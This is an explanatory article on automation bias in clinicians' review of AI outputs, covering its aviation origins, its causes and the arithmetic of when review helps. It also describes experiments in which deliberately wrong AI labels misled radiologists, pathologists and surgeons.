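# Automation bias in clinical review of AI outputs and audits

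## What automation bias is and what clinicians review

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgement. It matters in medicine because hospitals now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to read scans, estimate risks, suggest diagnoses and draft letters, and rely on clinicians to catch the mistakes. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) says this changes the clinician's role from decision-maker to AI reviewer, and calls the clinician "the final filter".

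Radiologists grade mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, on a standard scale called BI-RADS, where a 2 means a benign finding and a 4 means one suspicious enough for a biopsy. Suppose a radiologist is reading a mammogram that deserves a 4, but the software shows her a 2 before she has looked closely. With that number in mind, she finds a patch of tissue that could pass for benign and records a 2, and the patient goes home without a biopsy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues put 27 radiologists in a similar position. Wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of even the most experienced readers.

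One such case does not establish automation bias. The radiologist might have graded the image a 2 without any software, since good readers also misjudge hard images. Showing bias requires a comparison, such as between readers given right and wrong suggestions, or between the same reader's answers before and after seeing one. If she had first written down a 4 and then changed it to a 2, the case would be a negative consultation, in which a reviewer replaces a correct first judgement with a wrong one after seeing AI output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used this measure with 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images first without AI and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate in view. Negative consultations occurred at a rate of about 7%. Some of those reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, because people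 estimating by eye rarely give the same figure twice. The measure also cannot detect bias in a radiologist who sees the AI's answer before forming her own.

### Kinds of error

A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice. Electrocardiographs, which record the heart's electrical activity, have long printed a computer's interpretation with the trace. In a study cited in *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, clinicians accepted a mistaken computer reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the mistake led to unnecessary treatment with rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

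An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. There are many opportunities for this error in electronic prescribing, which Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) studied in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. Suppose a doctor prescribes an antibiotic to someone who already takes a blood thinner. The software usually warns about dangerous combinations, but its database lacks this one, so no alert appears and the doctor signs the prescription, even though both drugs are on the patient's list.

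Automation complacency means watching a usually reliable system less closely than its errors warrant. It can set in long before anything goes wrong. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. For example, a skin-lesion classifier that has been right for months may still return a confident "low risk" for a kind of image absent from its training data, and a tired clinician with a full waiting room has little reason to look again. Complacency often leads to an omission error. A commission error can happen without any lapse of attention, because a reviewer can see the contrary evidence and discount it. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), found that researchers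 had used "automation-induced complacency" and "over-reliance" as near-synonyms for automation bias.

Over-reliance means following AI output more than its accuracy justifies, and under-reliance means following it less. Both terms describe a pattern over many cases. Suppose a doctor working alone would be right in 90 cases out of 100. If she defers to a tool that is right in 99, she will be wrong in one case without having relied on the tool too much. If she defers to a tool that is right in only 70, she is relying on it too much, even in the cases where it is right. Under-reliance is also common. Goddard notes that clinicians routinely switch off or ignore the alarms on monitoring devices, and calls the neglect of helpful computer advice an error of dismissal. A nurse who silences a correct sepsis warning after a week of false ones has made that error. The nurse's decision is also an override,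 meaning a reviewer's decision that departs from the AI's output. Overrides can be right or wrong, so a high count of them is poor evidence of careful review.

### From the cockpit to the clinic

The concept of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied how people behaved as computers took over navigation and fault detection in the cockpit. In *Automation Bias*, they and their colleagues applied the term to errors that result from using automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut.

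*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an early test in which 80 undergraduates used a simple flight simulator, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the gauges were always accurate but the aid was not. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

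Yet the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students. The aid prevented more errors than it caused, but unaided students rarely made the errors it caused. The same pattern recurs in the medical studies, so an improvement in average accuracy doesn't show whether reviewers are catching a system's mistakes.

Results from professional pilots carry more weight than those from undergraduates earning course credit, who have little at stake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, then stated on a questionnaire that this warning alone was not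 enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots describing their decisions afterwards were liable to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, so a reviewer's sincere statement that she checked is weak evidence that she did.

Medical researchers encountered the problem before they adopted the name. In 1999 Friedman and colleagues tested two computer programs that suggested diagnoses. According to Goddard, the programs led doctors to add the correct diagnosis to their list in 12% of cases and to drop a correct one in 6%. *Automation bias*, a systematic review (a search of the literature under fixed rules) by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), brought the concept fully into health research. Later authors usually cite it by its print date of 2012. The review kept 74 of 13,821 papers, drawn from healthcare and several other fields. It concluded that decision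 support mostly improves performance, but that researchers often failed to recognise the new errors it can introduce.

Regulators have since adopted the term. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026, warning that automation bias can lead clinicians to over-rely on recommendations, especially when time is short, according to JD Supra's legal commentary *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing those systems to stay aware of automation bias. The Act's high-risk duties will not apply to AI built into medical devices until August 2, 2028, after a postponement reported in Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't*.

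### Findings, texts and audits

Some kinds of review are much harder than others. Sometimes the AI output is a finding about one patient, such as a label on a scan, a risk score or a suggested diagnosis. The reviewer is then the clinician responsible for that patient or image, and she usually has evidence that does not come from the software. She can look at the mammogram, read the heart trace or examine the patient. Scores are harder to check than labels because nothing visible corresponds to, for example, a 70% risk of sepsis. A doctor can at most check the inputs and compare the score with her own impression.

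In the US, under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, it lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. Software that analyses medical images cannot use that exemption, so the radiologist's mammogram tool is a device even if it shows the basis for its output.

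If a clinician accepts a false alarm from an AI cancer screening tool, further tests will usually expose the mistake within days or weeks. If she accepts a false reassurance, the cancer may be found only at the next screening round or when the patient falls ill, perhaps at another hospital, and nobody may tell her. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, so clinicians may defer most readily to the advice whose errors they are least likely to discover.

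Other outputs are texts to send or file, such as a reply to a patient's message, a visit note or a discharge summary. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, now write many of these. An LLM is an AI system trained on text that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and it can produce a false statement in the same fluent, confident prose as a true one. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that this fluency makes automation bias more likely, but reports finding no study that tested this directly.

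The clinician who signs a text is normally the one who reviews it. She can check a stated dose against the patient's record, but an omitted symptom is harder to catch because nothing in the draft shows that it is missing. For a visit note, she may have to rely mainly on her own memory of the conversation, which the tool can weaken. AHRQ cites the generation effect, the finding that people retain information better when they produce it themselves, and warns that clinicians who leave their notes to ambient scribes (software that turns a consultation into a written record) may recall patients' details less well. Clinicians also don't reliably hear about errors they miss. A patient confused by a message may write back the same day, while one who receives clear but wrong advice has no reason to. An error in a filed note can go unnoticed until another clinician acts on it.

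An audit is a report on a whole system. A fairness audit, for instance, checks whether a model's errors or benefits fall unequally on groups of patients. Its readers are likely to be a hospital committee deciding whether to buy or keep the software, along with data scientists, quality managers and sometimes a regulator. Clinicians may sit on the committee, but their clinical skill is of limited help in checking an audit. The claim that a model misses pneumonia no more often in women than in men is about rates over thousands of patients, so no single X-ray can confirm or refute it. Checking it means rerunning the analysis with the original data and code. A committee with only the finished report can check little beyond whether it is consistent and plausible.

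People who approve a faulty audit may never learn that it was faulty. If the audit misses that the model performs badly in one subgroup, a set of patients defined by one or more traits, each missed diagnosis in that group will look like isolated bad luck until someone counts them. Meanwhile, the model will go on scoring patients. The audit may also come from an automated auditor, meaning software, often an LLM with tools, that carries out some or all of the steps. Clinicians may then defer to the model, and the committee may defer to the software that audited it. The cockpit experiments and most of the medical ones tested people on single events with a known right answer, so they apply to audit review only by analogy.

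### How studies measure accuracy and deference

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test correctly flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. In an invented but plausible example, 1,000 women attend screening, 10 of them have cancer, and the software's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The software flags 9 of the 10 cancers and 99 of the 990 healthy women, so about eleven in twelve of the 108 flagged images are false alarms. The remaining cancer is among the 892 images it passed as normal. A radiologist reviewing these results has good reason to doubt the flags and very little to keep her alert through the rest. Researchers can calculate both measures for the software alone, the clinician alone and the two together, then compare them to see how the software's output affected the clinician's judgement.

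A randomised trial assigns clinicians by chance to work with or without the AI, or to receive either a warning about its errors or no warning. Because clinicians do not choose their group, a difference in results is unlikely to arise merely from, for example, keener doctors volunteering to use the new software.

A vignette is a written description of a real or invented patient, on which participants make decisions as they would in practice. Vignettes let researchers plant errors in the AI's output to see whether anyone catches them, without endangering a patient. They also remove the consequences and most of the interruptions of a working day. Goddard gave 20 prescribing vignettes to each of 26 British general practitioners, who chose a treatment, saw computer advice and could then change their answer. The advice was wrong 30% of the time. Accuracy over the 520 cases rose from 50.4% before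 the advice to 58.3% after it, but in 5.2% of cases a doctor switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

That last figure looks small partly because it is a share of all cases, including the 70% in which the advice was correct and gave no reason to abandon a right answer. The doctors made about 27 switches and saw wrong advice 156 times. If wrong advice prompted all of the switches, it overturned a correct prescription about one time in six, and the true rate of deference was higher still, because in many of those 156 cases the doctor's initial prescription was already wrong.

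## Why reviewers defer, and when deferring costs accuracy

Researchers give four main explanations for why reviewers defer: checking takes effort, reviewers' answers shift towards the first one they see, attention drops when errors are rare, and people check less when they share responsibility for the result. These explanations overlap but imply different remedies, so it matters which ones the evidence supports.

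### The effort of checking

People often decide how hard to think by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain, usually without noticing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) applies this idea from behavioural economics to AI advice. A doctor will probably check a drug alert if a glance is enough to confirm it, but may accept it unchecked if checking means searching through old letters. If reviewers defer to avoid effort, they should defer more when checking is harder and less when mistakes have worse consequences for them. An explanation of the AI's answer should help only if it makes the answer easier to check.

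In Lyell and colleagues' electronic-prescribing experiment, 120 medical students could look up drugs in a reference built into the software. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a later analysis of the same experiment, found that students who opened the reference spent 34% of their task time in it when they had no automated alerts, 26.6% with faulty alerts, and 18.2% with correct ones. When the software failed to flag a dangerous prescription, students who had not opened that drug's page were more likely to miss the problem. But among students who consulted the reference after a false alert, 45.9% still obeyed the alert, even though the text contradicted it.

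Harder cases did not produce more deference either. Lyell and colleagues expected students to make more errors when they had more drugs to prescribe or were interrupted, but found neither effect. A further analysis found that students who missed errors experienced less mental load than those who caught them, perhaps because catching an error takes mental effort. These findings fit poorly with the review *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), which linked automation bias to mental load and found the bias mainly in diagnostic tasks where the advice is hard to verify.

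A much larger experiment tested the effort explanation directly. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a greenhouse-gas figure "according to the AI", which the worker had to mark as correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually written the figures themselves to control the errors. Half of the workers also had to type in the right figure when the one shown was wrong.

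The people who had to type made fewer corrections and let more wrong figures through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research for policymakers, cites the experiment as evidence that people correct AI errors less when correcting takes extra effort. But those who had to type also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. When Beck and colleagues adjusted for attitudes, age and other differences, the gap in accuracy disappeared but the fall in corrections remained. Having to type made people more reluctant to overrule the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and did not reduce their overall accuracy in this task.

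Other results fit the effort explanation less well. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, although at £0.75 it may have been too small to matter. People who had expressed a favourable view of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more errors. Knowledge also mattered. Participants caught 82% of figures with a mistyped digit but only 31% of those that broke one of the task's definitions. Reviewers who don't know a definition may accept a figure that breaks it, whether it comes from an AI or a person. Nobody did the task without suggestions, so it is unclear how many of the definitional errors people would have made unaided.

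### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring is the outsized influence of the first piece of information on a later judgement. Rosbach and colleagues trace the idea to Tversky and Kahneman, who showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number can have this effect. A radiologist who sees "70% risk" before examining a scan may start from 70 and adjust downwards, but not far enough. She would do this even if checking took no effort, so making review easier would not prevent it. Having her write down her own estimate before seeing the AI's might, because it would give her a different starting point.

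People who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer can miss good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) covers ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time, and found that people seldom gave up their own answer for the AI's, even when the AI was right. Results were better when a second person independently judged the cases where the first person and the AI disagreed, and broke the tie. These tie-breakers sided with the AI more often than the first person did when it was right, and rejected it about as often when it was wrong.

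Anchoring is also a poor explanation for omission errors in prescribing, because when an alert fails to appear, the doctor has no figure to anchor on.

### Rare errors and slack attention

AHRQ warns that reviewers become complacent as errors become rarer. If this is right, they will probably catch a smaller share of a system's errors as the system improves.

Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, tested that prediction with simulated software. Online participants searched cloudy grey images for a perfect letter T among L-like shapes, while the software drew a box around any shape it supposedly identified as a T. The researchers varied its accuracy from 50% to 95% and warned participants that it could be wrong. Even poor software helped, because the task was easier whenever the box was right. But people were less likely to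 notice the software's errors when it was very accurate. They were also much better at rejecting a wrong box, which showed them where to look, than at finding a T the software had missed, which could be anywhere in the image.

The effort explanation predicts the same decline, since checking excellent software brings little reward. The two explanations differ on whether a reviewer who wants to stay alert can do so. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier research, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. It also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This suggests a limit on attention, not just a choice about where to direct it.

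Reviewers may not notice that their attention has slipped. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed 36 people overseeing a coding agent, which is software that writes and runs programs on request. Participants readily spotted faulty code when it failed visibly. When a defect passed the automatic checks, they often missed it while feeling highly confident. In earlier interviews, one user had described the process: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." (Bainbridge's older argument, that people who only supervise lose the practice they need to take over, concerns a slower process.)

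The annotation experiment found no such effect. The first three figures were all wrong for half of the participants and all correct for the rest, yet both groups did about equally well on the remaining seven. Ten tables may be too few for complacency to develop.

### Shared responsibility

Clinicians may check less because they believe someone or something else is also accountable for the result. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* suggests that clinicians who accept a system's guidance may be transferring responsibility for the decision to the machine. If this explanation is right, making one named person accountable should improve checking, while adding a second reviewer may help less than expected.

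A second reviewer could add little if each reviewer relaxes because the other is there. If two reviewers each catch 40% of the AI's errors and miss errors independently, together they catch 64%. If relaxing lowers each reviewer's rate to 25%, together they catch about 44%, barely more than the 40% one careful reviewer would catch alone.

The evidence for this explanation is thinner than for the others. According to *Check the box!*, a study of AI-assisted hiring, people in flight simulations showed less automation bias when experimenters held them responsible, but crews did no better than individuals. The hiring experiment gave little support. Participants responsible for the decision clicked on one level of detailed information 14.5 times on average, compared with 12.5 in the control group, but individuals within each group differed by far more than that.

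### Measuring reliance

Rosbach and colleagues, like Goddard, report negative consultations as a share of all assessments, and they note that studies in other medical fields have found rates of 6% to 11%. Such rates are hard to compare because they rise if the AI errs more often or if reviewers are more often right to begin with, even when reviewers are no more willing to defer.

A single agreement rate doesn't show how often reviewers accept wrong advice and how often they accept right advice, so it is more informative to count the two separately. Suppose software is right in 90% of yes/no cases, and two reviewers each agree with it 90% of the time. One disagrees only when the software is wrong, so she is always right, while the other disagrees at random and is right in 82% of cases.

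*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) covers 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, and separates those the AI got right from those it got wrong. Showing people the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI got right. On the questions it got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily be chance.

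For answers on a scale, such as a percentage, researchers use the weight of advice, w:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI estimate

A weight of 0 means the reviewer ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its estimate. Suppose a general practitioner puts a patient's cancer risk at 10%, the software puts it at 30%, and she settles on 20.8%. She has moved 10.8 of the 20 points between the two estimates, so the weight is 0.54. That was roughly the average in a study of general practitioners that Rosbach and colleagues cite. In research on advice in general, people move about 30% of the way toward the advice. The weight is undefined when the two estimates coincide, and negative when someone moves away from the advice.

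The weight measures how far the doctor moved, not whether she was right to move. If the true risk was 10%, she introduced an error of 10.8 points. If it was 30%, she cut her error from 20 points to 9.2. When the two estimates have independent errors, each should be weighted in inverse proportion to the square of its typical error. The best weight on the software's estimate is therefore 0.5 if both are equally accurate, but 0.8 if the doctor's errors are typically twice as large as the software's, in which case a weight of 0.54 would be under-reliance.

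### When review improves on the AI alone

For a yes/no decision, it is possible to work out exactly when review raises accuracy, because overturning a wrong output always gives the right answer. Let a be the AI's accuracy, s the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer overrides, and r the share of its wrong outputs that she overrides. The correct decisions after review are the right outputs she leaves alone plus the wrong ones she overturns:

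accuracy after review = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

This is higher than a only if

(1 − a)r > a × s

A reviewer improves on the software's accuracy only if her correct overrides outnumber her mistaken ones. Suppose the software is right in 90% of cases (a = 0.90), and she wrongly overrides 5% of its correct outputs (s = 0.05) and corrects 40% of its errors (r = 0.40). Out of 1,000 cases, the software gets 900 right and 100 wrong. She corrects 40 of the errors but wrongly overrides 45 of the correct outputs, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%.

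The table shows what the same reviewer would do to 1,000 outputs from software of different quality.

| AI accuracy (a) | Errors corrected (r = 0.40) | Correct outputs spoiled (s = 0.05) | Accuracy after review | Highest s at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80 | 40 | 0.840 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 40 | 45 | 0.895 | 4.4% |
| 0.98 | 8 | 49 | 0.939 | 0.8% |

When the software is 98% accurate, the reviewer's overrides improve accuracy only if she overrides fewer than one correct output in a hundred. If she still overrides 5% of them, she lowers accuracy even if she catches every error, because in 1,000 outputs she corrects 20 errors and introduces 49. In general, r/s must exceed a/(1 − a), where r and s are the shares of wrong and correct outputs she overrides and a is the software's accuracy. She has to be more than 9 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct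 one when the software is 90% accurate, and more than 49 times as likely when it is 98% accurate.

In practice, the limit on s is probably stricter, because r is likely to fall below 0.40 as the software improves. Matzen and colleagues found that people notice a smaller share of a system's errors when the system is very accurate. If r fell to 0.20 at 98% accuracy, s would have to stay below about 0.4%.

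People sometimes override an AI when their own answer is unlikely to be right. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants who had reason to worry about how they looked to others followed AI recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. They knew the recommendations were 85% accurate, but the answers they substituted were right only about 25% of the time.

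The same arithmetic affects how far the annotation experiment applies to clinics. Only three of the seven figures that counted towards the score were right, so a was about 0.43 and even random overriding would have raised accuracy. Suspicion of AI helps under those conditions, but with a tool that is 98% accurate, the sceptics' extra overrides could easily have introduced more errors than they corrected. Having to type in a correction discouraged both mistaken and correct overrides, so with such a tool it might even have improved the results.

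### What the formula leaves out

This comparison is with the AI acting alone. Where the law or a hospital's policy rules that out, what matters is whether the clinician does better with the software than without it. She may well do so even if her review makes the results less accurate than the software's own. A hospital will also struggle to find its values of s and r because, although it can easily count overrides, it must also learn later which outputs were right.

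The formula also gives every mistake the same weight. In the 90% example, suppose the 40 corrected errors were missed cancers and the 45 spoiled outputs led to unnecessary follow-up scans. Most patients would think the review worthwhile. At 98% accuracy, with 8 corrections against 49 spoiled outputs, the review is worthwhile if preventing one missed cancer justifies slightly more than six unnecessary scans. The harm can also depend on whether an estimate is too high or too low. Rosbach and colleagues explain that some genetic tests on tumours need a minimum share of tumour cells in the sample. Overestimating that share can produce a falsely negative result and misguided treatment, while underestimating it generally does less harm. A reviewer's value therefore depends on which errors she catches, and in the letter-search experiments people were worst at catching what the software had missed.

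A reviewer who has information the software lacks can be much more useful than her average skill suggests. A doctor may know that a shadow on a scan is an old surgical scar, or that a patient has stopped taking a drug still on the list. Suppose the software is 98% accurate over 1,000 cases, and she overrides it only in the 20 cases where she has such information. If she is right in 15 of them, she corrects 15 errors and spoils 5 correct outputs, so accuracy rises to 99%. If she sees only the image that the software has already analysed, she lacks this advantage and may find it difficult to judge the same cases the software gets wrong.

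Errors also cluster in a few cases. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, pathologists made 920 AI-assisted reviews, and on 19 slides both the pathologist and the AI got the diagnosis wrong. Those slides came from six cases, which had features such as damaged tissue or normal-looking cells over an invasive cancer. For four of the six, pathologists had made the correct diagnosis without the AI.

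When the cluster is a group of patients, average accuracy can hide serious harm. Suppose the software in the 90% example serves 1,000 patients, of whom 100 belong to a group for whom it is right only 60% of the time. It makes 40 of its 100 errors in that group. The reviewer overrides 5% of correct outputs in each group and corrects 40 errors, but only 2 of those corrections are in the smaller group. Accuracy falls from 60% to 59% in that group and is about 93% for the other 900 patients. If 16 of the 40 corrections had been in the smaller group, its accuracy would have risen to 73%, but overall accuracy would still have been 89.5%.

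## Experiments with wrong AI labels on images and patients

Hospitals seldom learn which of their software's outputs were wrong, so researchers study deference by deliberately attaching wrong labels to some cases and recording how often clinicians accept them.

### Wrong grades and wrong incision lines

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that each group graded correctly. The group sizes come from the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

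| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These percentages, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions, give an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced readers, 64% for the middle group and 71% for the very experienced. A reader who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%.

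The fall from 80% to 20% includes both the harm done by wrong suggestions and the help given by right ones. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with the radiologists' performance without AI. If inexperienced readers would have graded 60% of the images correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. If they would have graded only 40% correctly, the gain was 40 points and the loss 20.

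AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking experiment in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly marked an image as clear. They also looked less often, and for less time, at the cancers the AI missed. Some readers probably never examined the evidence properly, which fits the explanations based on effort and attention better than anchoring.

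Surgeons face a similar problem when software draws a suggested incision line over their view of the patient. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a surgical newsletter item, describes a controlled experiment in which 19 surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong overlays (60.6%). They accepted 76.9% of correct overlays, only 16 points more, so their main difficulty may have been telling correct overlays from wrong ones rather than blind deference.

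STITCHES reports an overall accuracy of 65.4% for the surgeons. If a judgment counted as accurate when the surgeon accepted a correct overlay or rejected a wrong one, about 69% of the overlays must have been correct, and a surgeon who accepted every overlay would have scored slightly higher than the group. The 60.6% is a rough estimate because each surgeon saw fewer than four wrong overlays on average.

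### Advice from a machine or from a colleague

These results leave open whether clinicians defer more readily to a machine than to a colleague. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short case description and a piece of advice, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts had written all the advice, but half of the participants, chosen at random, were led to believe that it came from an AI system, and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist.

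Radiologists diagnosed 40% more accurately with correct advice than with incorrect advice, and the other physicians 38% more accurately. The source they were told the advice came from made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it about as much. Clinicians' stated trust in AI is therefore a poor predictor of how they will use it.

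This complicates the idea of automation bias, because the physicians favoured the answer they were given over contrary evidence on the X-ray, apparently regardless of whether it came from a machine. The distinction may matter less to a hospital than it seems. Doctors usually consult a colleague about only some cases, and after looking at the case themselves, whereas software can give them an answer in every case before they have looked.

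Gaube and colleagues also suggest that some physicians are consistently susceptible to wrong advice. Among the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, and another 28% were right both times. But two cases per person are too few to tell whether someone is consistently susceptible. If every radiologist had an even chance of being right each time, 25% would have been wrong twice and 25% right twice, which is close to the actual result. Among the other physicians, 42% were wrong twice and 17% were right twice, which is also only slightly more than chance would produce in a group with their average error rate.

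The X-rays themselves made a clearer difference. Wrong advice hurt performance particularly in two cases where the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, areas where readers are known to miss findings. In another case, both groups did fairly well whatever the advice.

### What experience changes

Experience partly protected the mammogram readers from wrong suggestions. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists were almost as accurate as colleagues who averaged more than 15 years in the job, but the gap was wider when it was wrong. There were only five very experienced readers, but their scores were similar enough to one another that their advantage is unlikely to be chance. Inexperienced readers were also more likely than either of the other groups to follow a suggestion that was too high. In a clinic, that error would tend to cause unnecessary biopsies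 rather than missed cancers.

Rosbach and colleagues found a similar tendency among their pathology experts. Their average reliance was 0.51 on a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1. It fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, so the most experienced pathologists would be expected to score 0.18 lower than the least experienced, a real but modest difference. Among the X-ray readers, neither years of experience nor anything else Gaube and colleagues measured predicted who would follow wrong advice. Each person received only two pieces of wrong advice, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

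Less experienced clinicians also gain more when the software is right. In *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners worked first alone and then with AI to assess Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the gullet lining that can lead to cancer. Non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a wrong first answer after a correct suggestion. A novice who takes advice readily may therefore do better overall than one who resists it, if the software is good.

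*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an older study by Povyakalo and colleagues of computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious places on a scan. The software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best. An average over all readers would have hidden this difference. A skilled reader finds cancers that the software misses, so a lapse in her attention leads to more missed cancers than a less skilled reader's would.

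### A biased model and its explanations

The wrong labels in these experiments followed no pattern that a reader could learn. Real software often errs in a pattern, for instance by diagnosing pneumonia too readily in elderly patients. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues on this kind of bias, published in *JAMA* in December 2023. The 572 participants worked at hospitals in 13 US states. They read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

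The clinicians were 73% accurate on the first two cases, which they judged without AI. Predictions from a standard model raised this to 75.9%, and predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it to 61.7%. Two thirds of the clinicians had not known that an AI model could be biased in this way.

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, while the standard model raised it by 2.9. A hospital could easily overlook such a loss. If a model performed like the standard one for 90% of patients and like the biased one for the other 10%, clinicians' average accuracy would rise by about 1.5 points. The hospital might reasonably conclude that the software was working, even though accuracy for one patient in ten had fallen by more than 11 points. The average would not fall until the bias affected about one patient in five.

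Jabbour and colleagues also tested a popular safeguard by adding an explanation based on the X-ray image to some predictions. The explanations might have revealed that the model was relying on the wrong features. Clinicians' accuracy with the biased model was 63.9% with explanations and 61.7% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the standard model, it was 77.4% with explanations and 75.9% without.

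A smaller experiment had a similar result. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a map of the image areas behind it. The gain from adding the map was too small to distinguish from chance.

Such maps do little because they show the clinician where the model found its evidence but leave her to decide whether a highlighted patch of lung is pneumonia. If explanations reduce deference only when they make an answer easier to check, as the effort account in the previous section predicts, then a map would help mainly when it highlights something clearly irrelevant, such as a corner of the image outside the body. Explanations can even increase trust. Rosbach and colleagues displayed explanations alongside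 their AI's estimates and acknowledge that this may have made the pathologists rely on the AI more.

### Outcomes that contradict the label

Clinicians in practice might learn from experience that a tool is unreliable. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two experiments with a total of 223 physicians, excluding those who failed attention checks. The physicians had to imagine treating a fictional rare disease, "Lyndsay syndrome", with a fictional drug still under development, so that they could not rely on medical knowledge.

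Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of label. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct answer for both was 50, the difference between 70 and 20.

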